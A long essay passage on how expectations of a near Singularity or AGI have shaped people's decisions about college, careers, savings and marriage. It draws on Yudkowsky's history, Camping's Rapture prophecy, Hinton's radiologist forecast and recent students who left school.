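Another sign is a plan that never changes when the predicted date of the Singularity does. A four-year degree that doubles a person's output loses more work than it adds if only seven years are left, but adds far more than it loses if 20 are left. Someone who refused the degree on the first estimate and now accepts the second should at least redo the calculation. They may still refuse for other reasons, but if no date would change their answer, the date was not their reason for refusing.

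It is also telling if people drop only the obligations they are glad to lose. A short timeline counts against every investment with a distant payoff, including enjoyable ones. A student who gives up chemistry because the world will be unrecognisable in ten years, and then starts writing a fantasy series in twelve volumes, probably just didn't like chemistry. (If they expect to die in ten years and love every day of the writing, they may be perfectly consistent.)

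Yudkowsky does better on this test, because by his own account he put off comfort and private life as well as college. His choice also seems to have lost him support, which makes it hard to believe that he was only looking for an easy life. His sacrifices are a weaker reply to the suspicion that he wanted to matter, since people who want that will often give up a great deal for it, and the sacrifice can be part of the appeal. Sacrifice is also not always a good test for someone still at school. A student who is miserable there feels relief on leaving, and most of the loss comes years later in lower pay.

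The Singularitarians could also say that they had rejected passivity, the danger Sandberg had warned about in 1996. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) criticised Kurzweil for trying to predict the Singularity without trying to influence it. He wrote that whenever he had raised the idea of influencing it, Kurzweil had responded with "blank incomprehension". Ben Goertzel defended Kurzweil, arguing that helping people understand the Singularity was itself a way to improve it. Both Yudkowsky and Goertzel thought that believers should act, which answers the charge that the idea is an excuse for idleness, but someone could still work hard on the Singularity to avoid other work.

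Critics have motives as well. Aaronson admitted that his emotions and experiences coloured his view as much as Kurzweil's did Kurzweil's. One reader commenting on *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suspected Aaronson of starting from a wish that the Singularity would not happen yet and then collecting unrelated reasons to believe it. Hughes was describing rivals. By his account, libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed the left off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009, and he sympathised with the left. Anyone who spent eight years on a doctorate also has a reason to dislike the claim that such degrees are a waste of time.

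People with the same motive can also reach different conclusions. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More said he had always felt dissatisfied with the limits of human minds and bodies. This gave him a strong reason to hope for a Singularity, but in 1998 he had argued that it probably would not happen.

### Five dollars now or five hundred after the Rapture

Harold Camping, a Christian radio broadcaster in California, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, followed by five months of catastrophes and the end of the world in October. Smith (2011), a consultant to the Center for Bioethics and Culture, complained that people were joking about Camping while Time and the New York Times covered the Singularity respectfully. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* had already complained about credulous articles in the science press. The comparison was not always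 hostile. In his contribution to Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky had used "Techno-Rapture" as another name for the final stage of the Singularity.

*The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) measured how sincerely people believed in Camping's date, 21 May. The four economists offered his followers either $5 at once or a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks, after that date. For comparison, they made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but had not set a date.

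Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500 later. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modestly larger sum. Someone who cares only about the money should wait for the $500 if they think they have more than a 1% chance of being around to spend it, because 1% of $500 is $5. So the followers' choices imply that they were more than 99% sure of the date, unless something else made them turn down the later money.

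Doubt that the economists would pay probably doesn't explain their refusal, because the Adventists had the same reason for doubt and mostly waited. They may have wanted to show their faith to the researchers or to each other, but they gave up as much as $495 to do it, which is much stronger evidence of commitment than a sticker on a car. The groups were small, though, and people who agree to take part in such a study may not be typical believers.

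The experiment shows that people can sincerely hold an extreme belief about a date and act on it at real cost to themselves. It does not suggest that sincerity makes a belief more likely to be true, since 21 May passed without the predicted event. The followers could also have been completely sincere and still had a strong motive for believing. Augenblick and colleagues treated faith as something people demand, as they demand goods, because believing benefits them.

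Yudkowsky's sacrifices are therefore good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right.

They also set him apart from most people who expect the end of the world. Hughes cites a 2010 Pew Research Center survey in which 41% of Americans said they expected Jesus to return by 2050. Most of them presumably went on saving for retirement and sending their children to college. Some may have been much less sure than their answers suggested, and others may have thought they should live normally while they waited.

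The same offer would reveal much less about a typical Singularitarian, who has a probability in mind instead of a fixed day. Suppose someone thinks that the Singularity has a 10% chance of happening in any given year if it hasn't happened already, that money will be useless afterward, and that they could otherwise earn 5% interest. Offered $100 today or more in five years, they should hold out for about $216. Someone who never thinks about the Singularity should hold out for about $128, but an impatient person with no views on AI might easily ask for $216 too.

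### Where the comparison fails

*Irrational Certainty*, a transhumanist's essay about Camping's prophecy, draws "uncomfortable connections" between the prophecy and transhumanism. It objects less to the idea of the Singularity than to how sure some people were of it, and names Kurzweil as the main example. That criticism is fair to anyone who treats a date as settled, but it does not apply to a student who gives a near Singularity a 30% chance and plans accordingly.

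Wikipedia had also carried a list of differences between the Singularity and the Rapture. Hughes quoted the list and assumed that a Singularitarian had written it. The differences included an uncertain outcome, human causes, no special privileges for believers and no revenge on anyone else. He doubted some of these, because many Singularitarians expected to be among the winners and treated the trends as beyond human control. Most of the differences would not help a student, since a catastrophe would end a career whether or not it was an act of revenge.

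Belief in a near Singularity does differ from the list in one way that matters, because it rests on evidence. Camping worked out his date from the Bible, and nothing that happened in 2010 could have shown his followers that he was wrong. People who forecast AI can predict what machines should be able to do in the years before the Singularity, and then check. In 2016 researchers asked AI experts when machines would reach various milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts put six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% confidence ranges.

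People can also correct the larger forecast long before its date arrives. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a leading forecast of the early 2020s, centred its estimate for AGI on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this no longer seems plausible and says current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A student who had relied on the original forecast could have changed plans decades before 2050.

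Checks like these help only people who accept the result. Camping's prophecy also included one, since the earthquake was due five months before the end. When it did not come, he said the judgement had been spiritual and kept October as the date of the end.

Some parts of the case for skipping school are much easier to check than others. A law student can see each year how much legal work machines are doing, and can leave, stay or change subject, so the obsolescence argument is quite unlike a prophecy. The postponement argument depends on what happens after the Singularity, and nothing that happens before then can show whether people will have unlimited time. Someone who puts off having children until they have "forever" is in much the same position as Camping's followers, who could find out whether he was right only by waiting.

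## 2002 to 2022: what was said after the dates had passed

Yudkowsky had also named dates. He had wanted a superhuman AI by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, and both years passed without one. The nanotechnological war he had wanted the AI to prevent did not happen either. Vinge had nothing to retract, because his range ran to 2030, but Yudkowsky did. He wrote a good deal about his early mistakes, though surprisingly little about the dates.

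### "A different person"

On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This notice covers the plan with the 2010 deadline, the remark to Jones about having forever, and the refusal he sent Leitl in March 2001, but not his question to Finney in November 2002 about getting six years back. It is also too broad to show which opinions he gave up. He could have stopped believing that superhuman minds would be ethical and still thought that school wasted scarce years.

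Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays of 2008 are more specific. They include *Raised in Technophilia*, and he later collected them as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, using his own history to illustrate how irrational belief works. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalled that his parents used to tell him that experience mattered more than intelligence and that he would understand when he was older. He concluded instead that experience was no match for raw intelligence, and realised only in his twenties that as a child he could not have been more intelligent than his parents. He did not connect his belief about experience with college, but anyone who shares it will probably undervalue college, since much of what a bright 18-year-old gets from professors is their experience.

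In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky wrote that in 1997 he had thought so much was at stake that he had to go ahead at full speed with the best concepts he had. By 2008 he believed that a good reason for hurrying does not lower the standard the work has to meet. Nature, he wrote, "won't forgive you because there were so many excellent justifications for speed". He also admitted that he had been skilled at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and that he would have rejected his own position if he had been as hard on it.

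He was thinking of mistakes about the meaning of "intelligence" and "morality", but the same reasoning applies to leaving school. According to the urgency argument, people should start with what they know because there is no time to learn more. But starting early gains nothing if the work has a fixed standard that an untrained person can't reach. The essay also includes verse about how people see why they needed to learn something only after they have learned it. A student who hasn't had the training is therefore badly placed to guess whether it would raise their output by a tenth or double it.

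### What he had not studied

Yudkowsky had set his question to Finney in an imagined 2008. When that year came, he compared himself in *The Level Above Mine* (2008) with E. T. Jaynes, a master of probability theory, and the mathematician John Conway, and considered whether he had less talent. He then raised a "sadder" possibility, that he had spent too much of his youth gathering resources for his work and too little of it on mathematics. He called this choice irrevocable. He pictured reaching his limit at 40 and being able only to pass those resources on to someone still young enough to learn.

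Leitl had warned him of something very similar in 2001. The regret also shows a weakness in the question to Finney, which relied on the assumption that study, unlike urgent work, can wait. If people learn mathematics much more easily when they are young, those who put it off also lose something permanently.

He was not saying he should have gone to college, though. In the same essay, he cited a person who had earnestly told him he was really bright and "ought to go to college" as an example of how badly people judge ability far above their own. He could have studied mathematics full-time without enrolling anywhere. By his account, the effort of finding support got in the way, and Finney had recommended a degree partly because it would make support easier to find.

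Yudkowsky said more about this in video answers to readers' questions, which he filmed on 11 December 2009, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he says he has not been able to study "anywhere near as much as I need to know" and will have to take time off to learn more mathematics after finishing his book. He also praises *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for making him realise that the field had made far more progress than people gave it credit for.

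In 2001 he had dismissed academic AI as "not very advanced". The first edition of Russell and Norvig's book came out in 1995, so a computer science student of his age could easily have read it by then. This is some of the best evidence that skipping college left him without knowledge he needed for the work. He did eventually find the book, though, and reading it took him much less time than a four-year degree would have.

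His advice about teaching oneself had become more cautious. He had once thought that anyone could do it and that college was useful only for getting hired. By the time of the video he thought college was even less valuable, but also that learning alone might be a lot harder for the average person than it had been for him. His advice, which did not seem to depend on a near Singularity, was to consider what they were going to do, whether anyone would let them do it without the credential, and how much of it they could learn by themselves. He thought programming suited the self-taught because employers can look at the code.

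### Another answer about the doctorate

People kept telling Yudkowsky to get a doctorate. His fullest reply, *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), distinguishes the reason people give for rejecting an idea from what actually made them reject it. In his example, someone hears about superintelligence, thinks of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and immediately dismisses it. When asked why, they look for a respectable reason and notice that the speaker has no PhD. Yudkowsky argued that if he had one, they would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He thought academic credentials alone would start to overcome a stranger's first impression at about the level of a Nobel prize.

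He again used Drexler as his example, adding that the technical details and the doctorate had taken Drexler six years. But he left out of this essay his 2002 argument that the years were too precious to spend on a degree. In a postscript, which MinibearRex (2012) later reposted on LessWrong, he offered to write and defend a thesis in analytic philosophy if a professor would let him skip everything else. He had a theory ready about choices whose results depend on how well someone has predicted them. One reader in the LessWrong thread wrote that somebody had taken up the proposal but that it "didn't go through".

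Hanson replied that people can have several real objections at once, and that Yudkowsky should care more about experts who could build on his work than about strangers. Another commenter, poke, thought that a doctorate would change the speaker more than the audience, because it forces people to work on problems that a self-taught person would dismiss as trivial. A third commenter extended this point, saying that scientists in training build detailed models and then watch nine out of ten fail, which makes them less willing to extrapolate. The commenter concluded that a real doctorate would make Yudkowsky's ideas better as well as more acceptable, but thought that by 2008 it would be a waste of his time.

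A graduate student in computer vision disagreed with both of them. He had many ideas about theory but spent most of his days writing software widgets for sociologists, because that made his adviser look good. If his experience is typical, a doctorate teaches less about failed models than its defenders suppose. But the critics had found a gap in Yudkowsky's essay, which considers only whether a degree would persuade other people. One commenter joked that "come back when you have a PhD" might mean that earning one would make Yudkowsky stop believing his own claims. If so, someone who still believed them after earning the degree would be more convincing.

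By October 2014, LessWrong readers were no longer sure whether Yudkowsky had ever said that a degree was a waste of time. They were discussing a mocking blog post whose author seemed to recall him claiming that he didn't need one because the Singularity was so near. One reader cited Wired's paraphrase as close enough, but could not tell how accurate it was. Yudkowsky's messages to Leitl and Finney settle most of the question. The blogger was right about the reason, but wrong if he meant that Yudkowsky saw no value in a degree.

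In a 2016 interview for Scientific American, the journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether college was overrated. Yudkowsky said it would be very surprising if it were underrated, because people feel they ought to praise it. He accepted economists' view that college has mostly become a "positional good", valuable because it puts its owner ahead of others. Like Caplan's signalling theory, this complaint about colleges would apply even if nobody ever built an AI. In the same interview he said that no graph could show when AI would become able to improve itself, and that people could not know it "to be near" any more than they could know it to be far.

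Someone this uncertain has little reason to skip college. If a student thinks the Singularity is equally likely to come in any of the next hundred years, enrolling would gain them nearly $700,000 on average, based on the earlier figures for a four-year degree.

### Advice to everyone else

Yudkowsky's advice to supporters changed more than his view of college. In 2000 he wanted volunteers to write the AI's core, although he already expected to need rich donors. His LessWrong essay *Money* (2009) retells an old economics puzzle about a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering at a soup kitchen. If the lawyer instead worked an extra hour and donated the pay, it would hire someone to work there for five hours. Yudkowsky concluded that people who want to get something done should pay full-time specialists to do it.

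He applied this to the Singularity Institute in his December 2009 video answers. When asked how readers could help save the human race, he told them to find whatever they were best at. Those who were best at inventing new mathematics for AI should work for the institute, and those who were best at investment banking should work on Wall Street and give the institute as much money as they could bear to. He said he had been lucky not to face this choice, because he could work on the problem directly.

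Another reader asked whether these were the only two legitimate careers for an intelligent person. Yudkowsky said yes, "with a number of little details added". One was that a banker earning $500,000 should perhaps live on $100,000 instead of $50,000, because more people would follow a less miserable example. He added that none of the institute's Wall Street donors gave anything like that share of their income.

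Investment banks mostly hire graduates, so this advice sends many people back to college. The arithmetic behind the urgency argument against school can also justify a degree. A banker who donates $400,000 a year could pay eight researchers $50,000 each. If training makes someone eight times as useful, a four-year degree is worthwhile as long as more than about four years and seven months remain. New bankers don't earn $500,000, so the break-even time would be longer. The money also helps only if there are eight people worth hiring, and Yudkowsky doubted that there were many. He thought that billions of dollars poured into the field would mostly produce noise.

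Yudkowsky was as discouraging in person. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he recalled having trouble explaining to an eager volunteer with a master's degree in chemistry that the volunteer "didn't have a hope" of working on safe AI. As in his 1999 reply to Jones, Yudkowsky did not tell most people to live as he did, but ten years later he added an alternative for them that was close to an ordinary career. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, later called it "earning to give".

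He still thought the situation was urgent, and called the present "crunch time" for the whole human species, the hour before the final exam. But he also said that it might last "a decade, or 30 years", which would justify different plans. To be worth the time, a four-year degree has to make a person about 67% more productive if ten years are left, but only about 15% more productive if 30 are left.

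### Paying students to leave

In 2011 the investor Peter Thiel, who had given money to the Singularity Institute, began paying people under 20 to leave college. Fellows received $100,000 over two years to pursue their own projects. The fellowship's stated aim was to show that bright, ambitious young people don't need college and can often spend the four years better, which could be true even if nobody ever builds a superhuman AI. It would be easy to confuse this with the urgency argument, because Thiel had told an audience at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, that he wished string theorists would work on AI or ageing instead.

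Trying also cost little. If a school-leaver could earn about $35,000 a year, as in the earlier example, a fellow who took the grant, failed, and then went to college would end a normal career only about $30,000 behind a classmate who had enrolled straight away. Few people who leave school because they expect the Singularity get such terms.

Goertzel, who had defended Kurzweil against Yudkowsky in 2002, doubted that the fellowship proved anything about college. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argued that it had become a social network for young entrepreneurs, and that the contacts were worth more than the cash. In his view, it showed that leaving college is a good idea for someone with a promising technology business and Silicon Valley investors ready to back it, but it showed little about anyone else. He had watched Singularity University change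 in the same way. Its founders first talked about how to speed up AI and radical life extension, but within a few years it mostly taught people to start companies.

Goertzel had many criticisms of universities, including rote learning and rigid divisions between subjects. But he thought that for nearly a thousand years they had done more than any other institution to let people develop ideas with no immediate payoff. As evidence, he claimed that university professors had invented every deep-learning algorithm the big technology companies were using. That is no longer true, since researchers mostly at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. His broader point holds up better, because people who leave college for a long-term cause still have to pay rent, and investors want returns within a few years.

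Some fellows have done extremely well. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Dylan Field co-founded the design company Figma. But Thiel's staff chose the fellows because they already looked likely to succeed. Measuring the effect of leaving college would require comparing them with finalists who narrowly missed a place and stayed enrolled, and nobody appears to have published that comparison.

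### Garfinkel's review and the objections to it

In 2022 Yudkowsky was telling people that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought some of them were accepting this on his authority. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by Garfinkel, reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed his small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's later view that a few programmers with one deep insight and little computing power might suddenly build an AI that transformed the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

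That last forecast had shaped the career advice too. In the video answers, Yudkowsky said that saving the species would depend, metaphorically, on nine people and "a brain in a box in a basement", with everyone else's work feeding into theirs. Almost nobody can help directly if AI is built that way, but many more people can if large companies build it with thousands of staff.

Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He conceded that it might be unfair to use something written at 20, but did not think 20 was very young. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays explain why he was slow to see that a superhuman AI could be dangerous, but not why he had expected one so soon. This is true of the essays discussed above, in which Yudkowsky regretted his haste but never explained what had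 been wrong with the date that made him hurry.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly. He wrote that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most others have clean records because they never made any big claims. Over the previous decade, people concerned about AI had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views, and Ngo considered this much better evidence than a few failed forecasts from Yudkowsky's youth. Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether to trust their probabilities. He later commented that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

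They were partly talking about different decisions. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but argued that even if his probabilities were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would rarely change which projects a donor ought to fund. It could change a student's decision, because the four-year degree in the earlier example is a bad investment if the yearly chance of a Singularity is 15%, but worth starting if it is 7.5%. So a student can agree with Ngo that Yudkowsky's concerns should be taken seriously and still need Garfinkel's warning when deciding whether to enrol.

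### One success

On one view, Yudkowsky made a mistake when he gave up training and credibility for a deadline that turned out to be wrong. He said himself that he did not know enough mathematics, his institute had trouble raising money, and Garfinkel found little sign that his technical work of the early 2000s had been useful for building AI. On another view, his choice was a triumph, because he founded a research field that no university would have let him found. Garfinkel, his critic, names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the concern about misaligned AI.

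The two views are compatible, since he could have lost a lot and still achieved more than most people with doctorates. But his achievements do not vindicate the reason he gave at the time. He skipped college to build an AI before 2010, and neither he nor anyone else built one by then. Instead, he persuaded other people that building one might kill them, and much of the writing that did so dates from 2006 or later. Someone who started college in 1998 could have had a degree by 2002 and even a doctorate by 2006.

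It is harder to say whether a degree would have stopped Yudkowsky from having those ideas. Graduate school might have made him drop anything so speculative, as poke hoped it would. But Bostrom earned a doctorate from the London School of Economics, took a post at Oxford, and worked on the same problem. So at least one person could do this work inside a university, though Bostrom might have found it harder without Yudkowsky working outside one.

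Yudkowsky's success is also not evidence that others should leave school, since people have heard of him because he succeeded. Someone who read "Staring into the Singularity" in 1997, dropped out, worked on an AI for five years and gave up would have had little reason to write about it, and few readers if they had.

Suppose that 1,000 people left school for this reason. If one in 100 of them went on to do something important, there would almost certainly be at least one famous success. If only one in 1,000 did, the chance would still be 63%. Seeing a famous success therefore raises the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by a factor of only about 1.6. To learn more, someone would have to count the failures and find out how many equally able people did something important after staying in school. Nobody kept such a list of the Extropians' readers. Crocker, the programmer who never enrolled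 and sometimes thought he should have, is in the record only because he happened to answer an email about somebody else.

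## 2016 to 2026: the argument returns among AI workers and students

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research led to much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". (Radiologists are the doctors who interpret medical scans.) He was applying the obsolescence argument to a single profession. Nobody counted how many of the Extropians' readers left school, but Hinton's prediction can be checked, because he gave dates and governments and hospitals count doctors.

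### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, or by 2021. Inside Story quotes him as adding, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," which would move the date to 2026.

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% over the decade, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Hospitals were short of radiologists in May 2026, with 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than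 in 2016.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that it takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest is spent on tasks such as talking to patients, coordinating with colleagues and working out whether to trust a scan. If machines did all the reading, the same staff could handle at most 50% more work, and hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that.

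Demand has grown quickly, with caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster. That growth might not have protected every job if machines had taken over all the reading, but Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

A student choosing a specialty now can't rely equally on all of this, because governments can change payment rules and a machine that reads scans today may be able to do more of the other two-thirds by 2035. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' work, thinks radiology shows that most jobs are fairly safe in the medium run unless AI makes a "quantum leap" to AGI. Someone who expects that leap within five years can accept what has happened in radiology and still worry about going to medical school.

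Hinton backed away from the forecast in 2025, explaining that he had been speaking only about image analysis and that radiologists would work alongside AI. This makes his prediction easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice, because a machine that does a third of a radiologist's job is no reason to stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, also separates the prediction from the advice. He recalls that none of the other experts on stage objected.

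Hinton said machines might surpass radiologists in five years or in ten, and he advised against training more of them in either case. That advice was doubtful even on his own dates. A doctor who began a five-year radiology residency in 2016 would have finished in 2021. If machines had made radiologists unnecessary by then, the training would have been wasted, but if that had taken until 2026, the doctor would have had five years of very good pay.

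Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI will deter medical students from radiology and worsen the shortage of radiologists. A worse shortage would also raise the pay of students who enter the field anyway, at least as long as AI doesn't replace them.

### Pensions and weddings

Some AI workers have applied short timelines to their savings. American employers commonly match some of their staff's contributions to 401(k) retirement accounts, but MIRI does not. A spokesperson told TIME (2023) that AI would be so disruptive, "for worse or for better", that "the notion of traditional retirement planning is moot".

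This reason combines the extinction argument with the hope behind the postponement argument. MIRI's staff will not need pensions if AI causes human extinction, and they may not need them if it creates unlimited wealth. The reason does not cover the case in which AI changes the world less than MIRI expects and the staff grow old as usual.

How much that case matters depends on its probability. If savings grow by 5% a year after inflation and become worthless at the Singularity, a dollar saved is worth more on average than a dollar spent today only when the yearly chance of a Singularity is below about 4.8%. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, the limit for someone retiring in 30 years rises to about 6.9%. MIRI's policy therefore deprives an employee who puts the yearly chance at 2% of a valuable benefit, but makes little difference to one who puts it at 15%. The calculation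 also understates the value of saving, since a dollar is worth more to an 80-year-old with no other income than to the same person at 30 with a salary.

Unlike college, saving is easy to adjust. A worker can reconsider every month and can still spend any savings that turn out to be unnecessary, though withdrawing them early may mean paying a penalty.

LessWrong readers reached very different conclusions from similar forecasts. In answers to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, apparently from around 2022, a programmer who had taken "enormous quality of life hits" to retire early said they were now spending more. Another reader had asked out their crushes, which "worked out well", and a particle physicist was moving into AI safety. One person saw no point in retirement planning or cryonics because they thought "we're all dead soon". In 1996 McCluskey had also cared less about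 cryonics, but because he was hopeful about the Singularity.

The most detailed answer came from a newly qualified doctor in India who thought it more likely than not that they would be dead by their forties. The doctor was still saving money, planning to emigrate, and intending to marry and have children. They preferred psychiatry to radiology and surgery because they expected psychiatric patients to keep wanting human contact, and they ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years. They reasoned that a fast arrival of AGI would either fix everything or kill everyone, regardless of what the doctor had saved. Savings would matter only if AI arrived slowly and put people out of work for years, so the doctor planned for that.

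This is a good rule when preparing for the slow case requires little sacrifice, but less so when it uses up years the person would otherwise enjoy, as the programmer's twenties show. Someone who dies at 35 after a decade of frugality has lost the enjoyment they gave up, even if the savings made no difference to how they died.

Another reader considered a person who expects AGI in 10 to 200 years, with 20 years the most likely. With a range that wide, the most likely date is a poor guide to how long the person has. The reader thought such a person "probably shouldn't do anything particularly weird" and should watch for signs that AGI is five or ten years away.

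Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast once centred on the 2050s. She now expects AI agents far better than any human expert within seven or eight years. In *Til death or the Singularity*, written when she was 31, she puts the chance that AI will kill her before she turns 40 at one in six. If she survives, she expects her life to become much longer and stranger, perhaps with the option of uploading her mind to a computer.

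Spread evenly over nine years, a one-in-six risk is about 2% a year. In the earlier example, the break-even rate was about 10%, so this risk is far too low for the extinction argument to rule out a degree. But Cotra also wrote that a marriage beginning now has an expected length of "something like ten years", because couples should promise to stay together only until death or the Singularity. If the yearly chance of either is constant, an average of ten years implies a 10% chance each year. A student who used her estimates would therefore be close to breaking even, mostly because of what might happen to the job market and only slightly because of the risk of dying.

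Cotra compared marrying to a wedding before heading off to war, and she was grateful to have someone's hand to hold. She did not conclude that people should put marriage off. Yudkowsky had told Jones in 1999 that he would have forever to catch up on his life, and a person who expects a very long life could still make that argument. But at Cotra's odds, one in six people who waited to marry would never get the chance, and the rest would face the most frightening years without a spouse.

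Two friends argued about how to spend the years before the Singularity on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, proposed working fast on AI risk but living slowly. She admitted that this was a kind of denial, but she wanted it anyway because counting down to the Singularity made her less invested in other people. She wrote that to be happy for a friend who gets engaged, she has to imagine the marriage lasting for decades.

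Sarah also warned against pitying the "sweet summer children" who dream of studying computer science. The people who pity them could be wrong about AI, and she did not want to see others that way even if they were right. She also argued on practical grounds that believing time is short makes each chance look like one of the last, which leads people to make rash choices and overlook opportunities that take longer to produce results.

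Rafael Ruiz, a philosopher, replied that slowness was avoidance. He applied the urgency argument to his whole life, saying that he wanted to live at high speed because there might be a decade left in which to influence what happens, and that he could do without weddings. One commenter objected that Ruiz had given no reason to think that taking in more information faster improves judgement, and that people need time to correct mistakes when working on complex problems. Another asked whether good experiences don't matter more if little life is left.

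Ruiz's essay defends hurrying, but he was working on a doctorate at the time and had not found that hurrying required leaving university. He said he would give different advice to someone working directly on AI safety, who might do better to study one topic in depth. Sarah's rule resembles James Rogers's 1996 proposal that people act as though the Singularity would never happen, but she applies it only to private life and exempts work on AI.

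### Students who left and students who stayed

In August 2025 Forbes reported that some students had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because of AGI. One MIT student, Alice Blair, left for reasons that match the extinction argument. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she feared she would not live to graduate, and thought human extinction would result in "a large majority of the scenarios". She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, but was apparently disappointed. She did not plan to return.

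Her work since then fits the urgency argument better. Blair's LessWrong profile, *Alice Blair*, lists newsletters on AI safety into the spring of 2026 and essays on how AI models behave when people test them. A student who enrolled in 2023 would normally graduate in 2027, so her fear about graduation has not yet come true or been refuted. By leaving, she gained at least a year to work on the problem, and the value of that year doesn't depend on her fear coming true.

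Nikola Jurković, who had counted each year of college as a year lost from a short career, guessed that AGI was about four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. He is the article's best-known defender of leaving college, but he had finished his own degree. According to *Nikola Jurkovic*, a staff profile, his degree was in "Artificial Intelligence and Society", and he now does forecasting and tests AI models at METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

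The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely" because problems such as hallucination and faulty reasoning remained unsolved. He also called extinction far-fetched. If he is right, Blair's reason fails. But his forecast extends only to August 2030, and a student who expects AGI in 2033 could agree with him and still find a doctorate hard to justify.

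In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes the same circle more fully. The writer estimated that around ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI in three years, and that more than 100 were considering work on AI safety. So even among students who took the idea seriously, most were still enrolled.

When friends asked whether to drop out of college, the writer asked, "Drop out to do what?" The writer encouraged those leaving for a full-time job in AI safety, but hesitated if they planned to study alone and look for a job, because they could do both from college without a gap on their CV. The question calls for a particular piece of work that would start sooner, which the urgency argument often lacks.

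The writer, a foreign student, needed the degree to stay in the United States and would otherwise probably have left by the third year. They chose easier courses and designed their own major, which by their estimate freed hundreds of hours for research. They now regret skipping some advanced statistics that they turned out to need for their job. Yudkowsky had a similar but much larger regret about mathematics in 2008.

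The writer's median estimate was that AGI was 20 years away when they were a first-year student and three years away when they were a senior, and it has since gone back up to five. If AGI is 20 years away, a four-year degree has to raise a person's output by a quarter to make up for the time it takes, but if AGI is five years away, the degree has to multiply their output by five. A student who made a permanent decision in any one of those years would soon have been relying on an estimate they no longer believed. A leave of absence is therefore far more useful to someone whose views change this quickly than to someone with a fixed forecast.

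Other students are thinking mainly about their own lives. *Less Wronger numb89's Shortform* is by a 19-year-old mathematics student in Europe who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and expected AGI to do their "brain work" better and more cheaply by the time they graduated in 2027. They considered learning a manual trade and spending two or three years travelling and enjoying life before a possible collapse. Learning a trade follows from the obsolescence argument, and travelling follows from the extinction argument. They also said they found their studies hard and were not enjoying them, which is a reason to consider leaving regardless of AI.

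Someone who had left a master's degree because of AI answered, "I would suggest no, don't do it." They already had a bachelor's degree and had left to help with the problem, without expecting a better life. They suggested taking a break or changing subject, and feared that students who quit over *AI 2027* and later regretted it would become "another scandal proving how cult-like we are". Another reader, who had lived in a country with high unemployment, doubted that a trade would be safe, because when many people lose their jobs, the good jobs that remain fill up quickly and households put off repairs or do them themselves.

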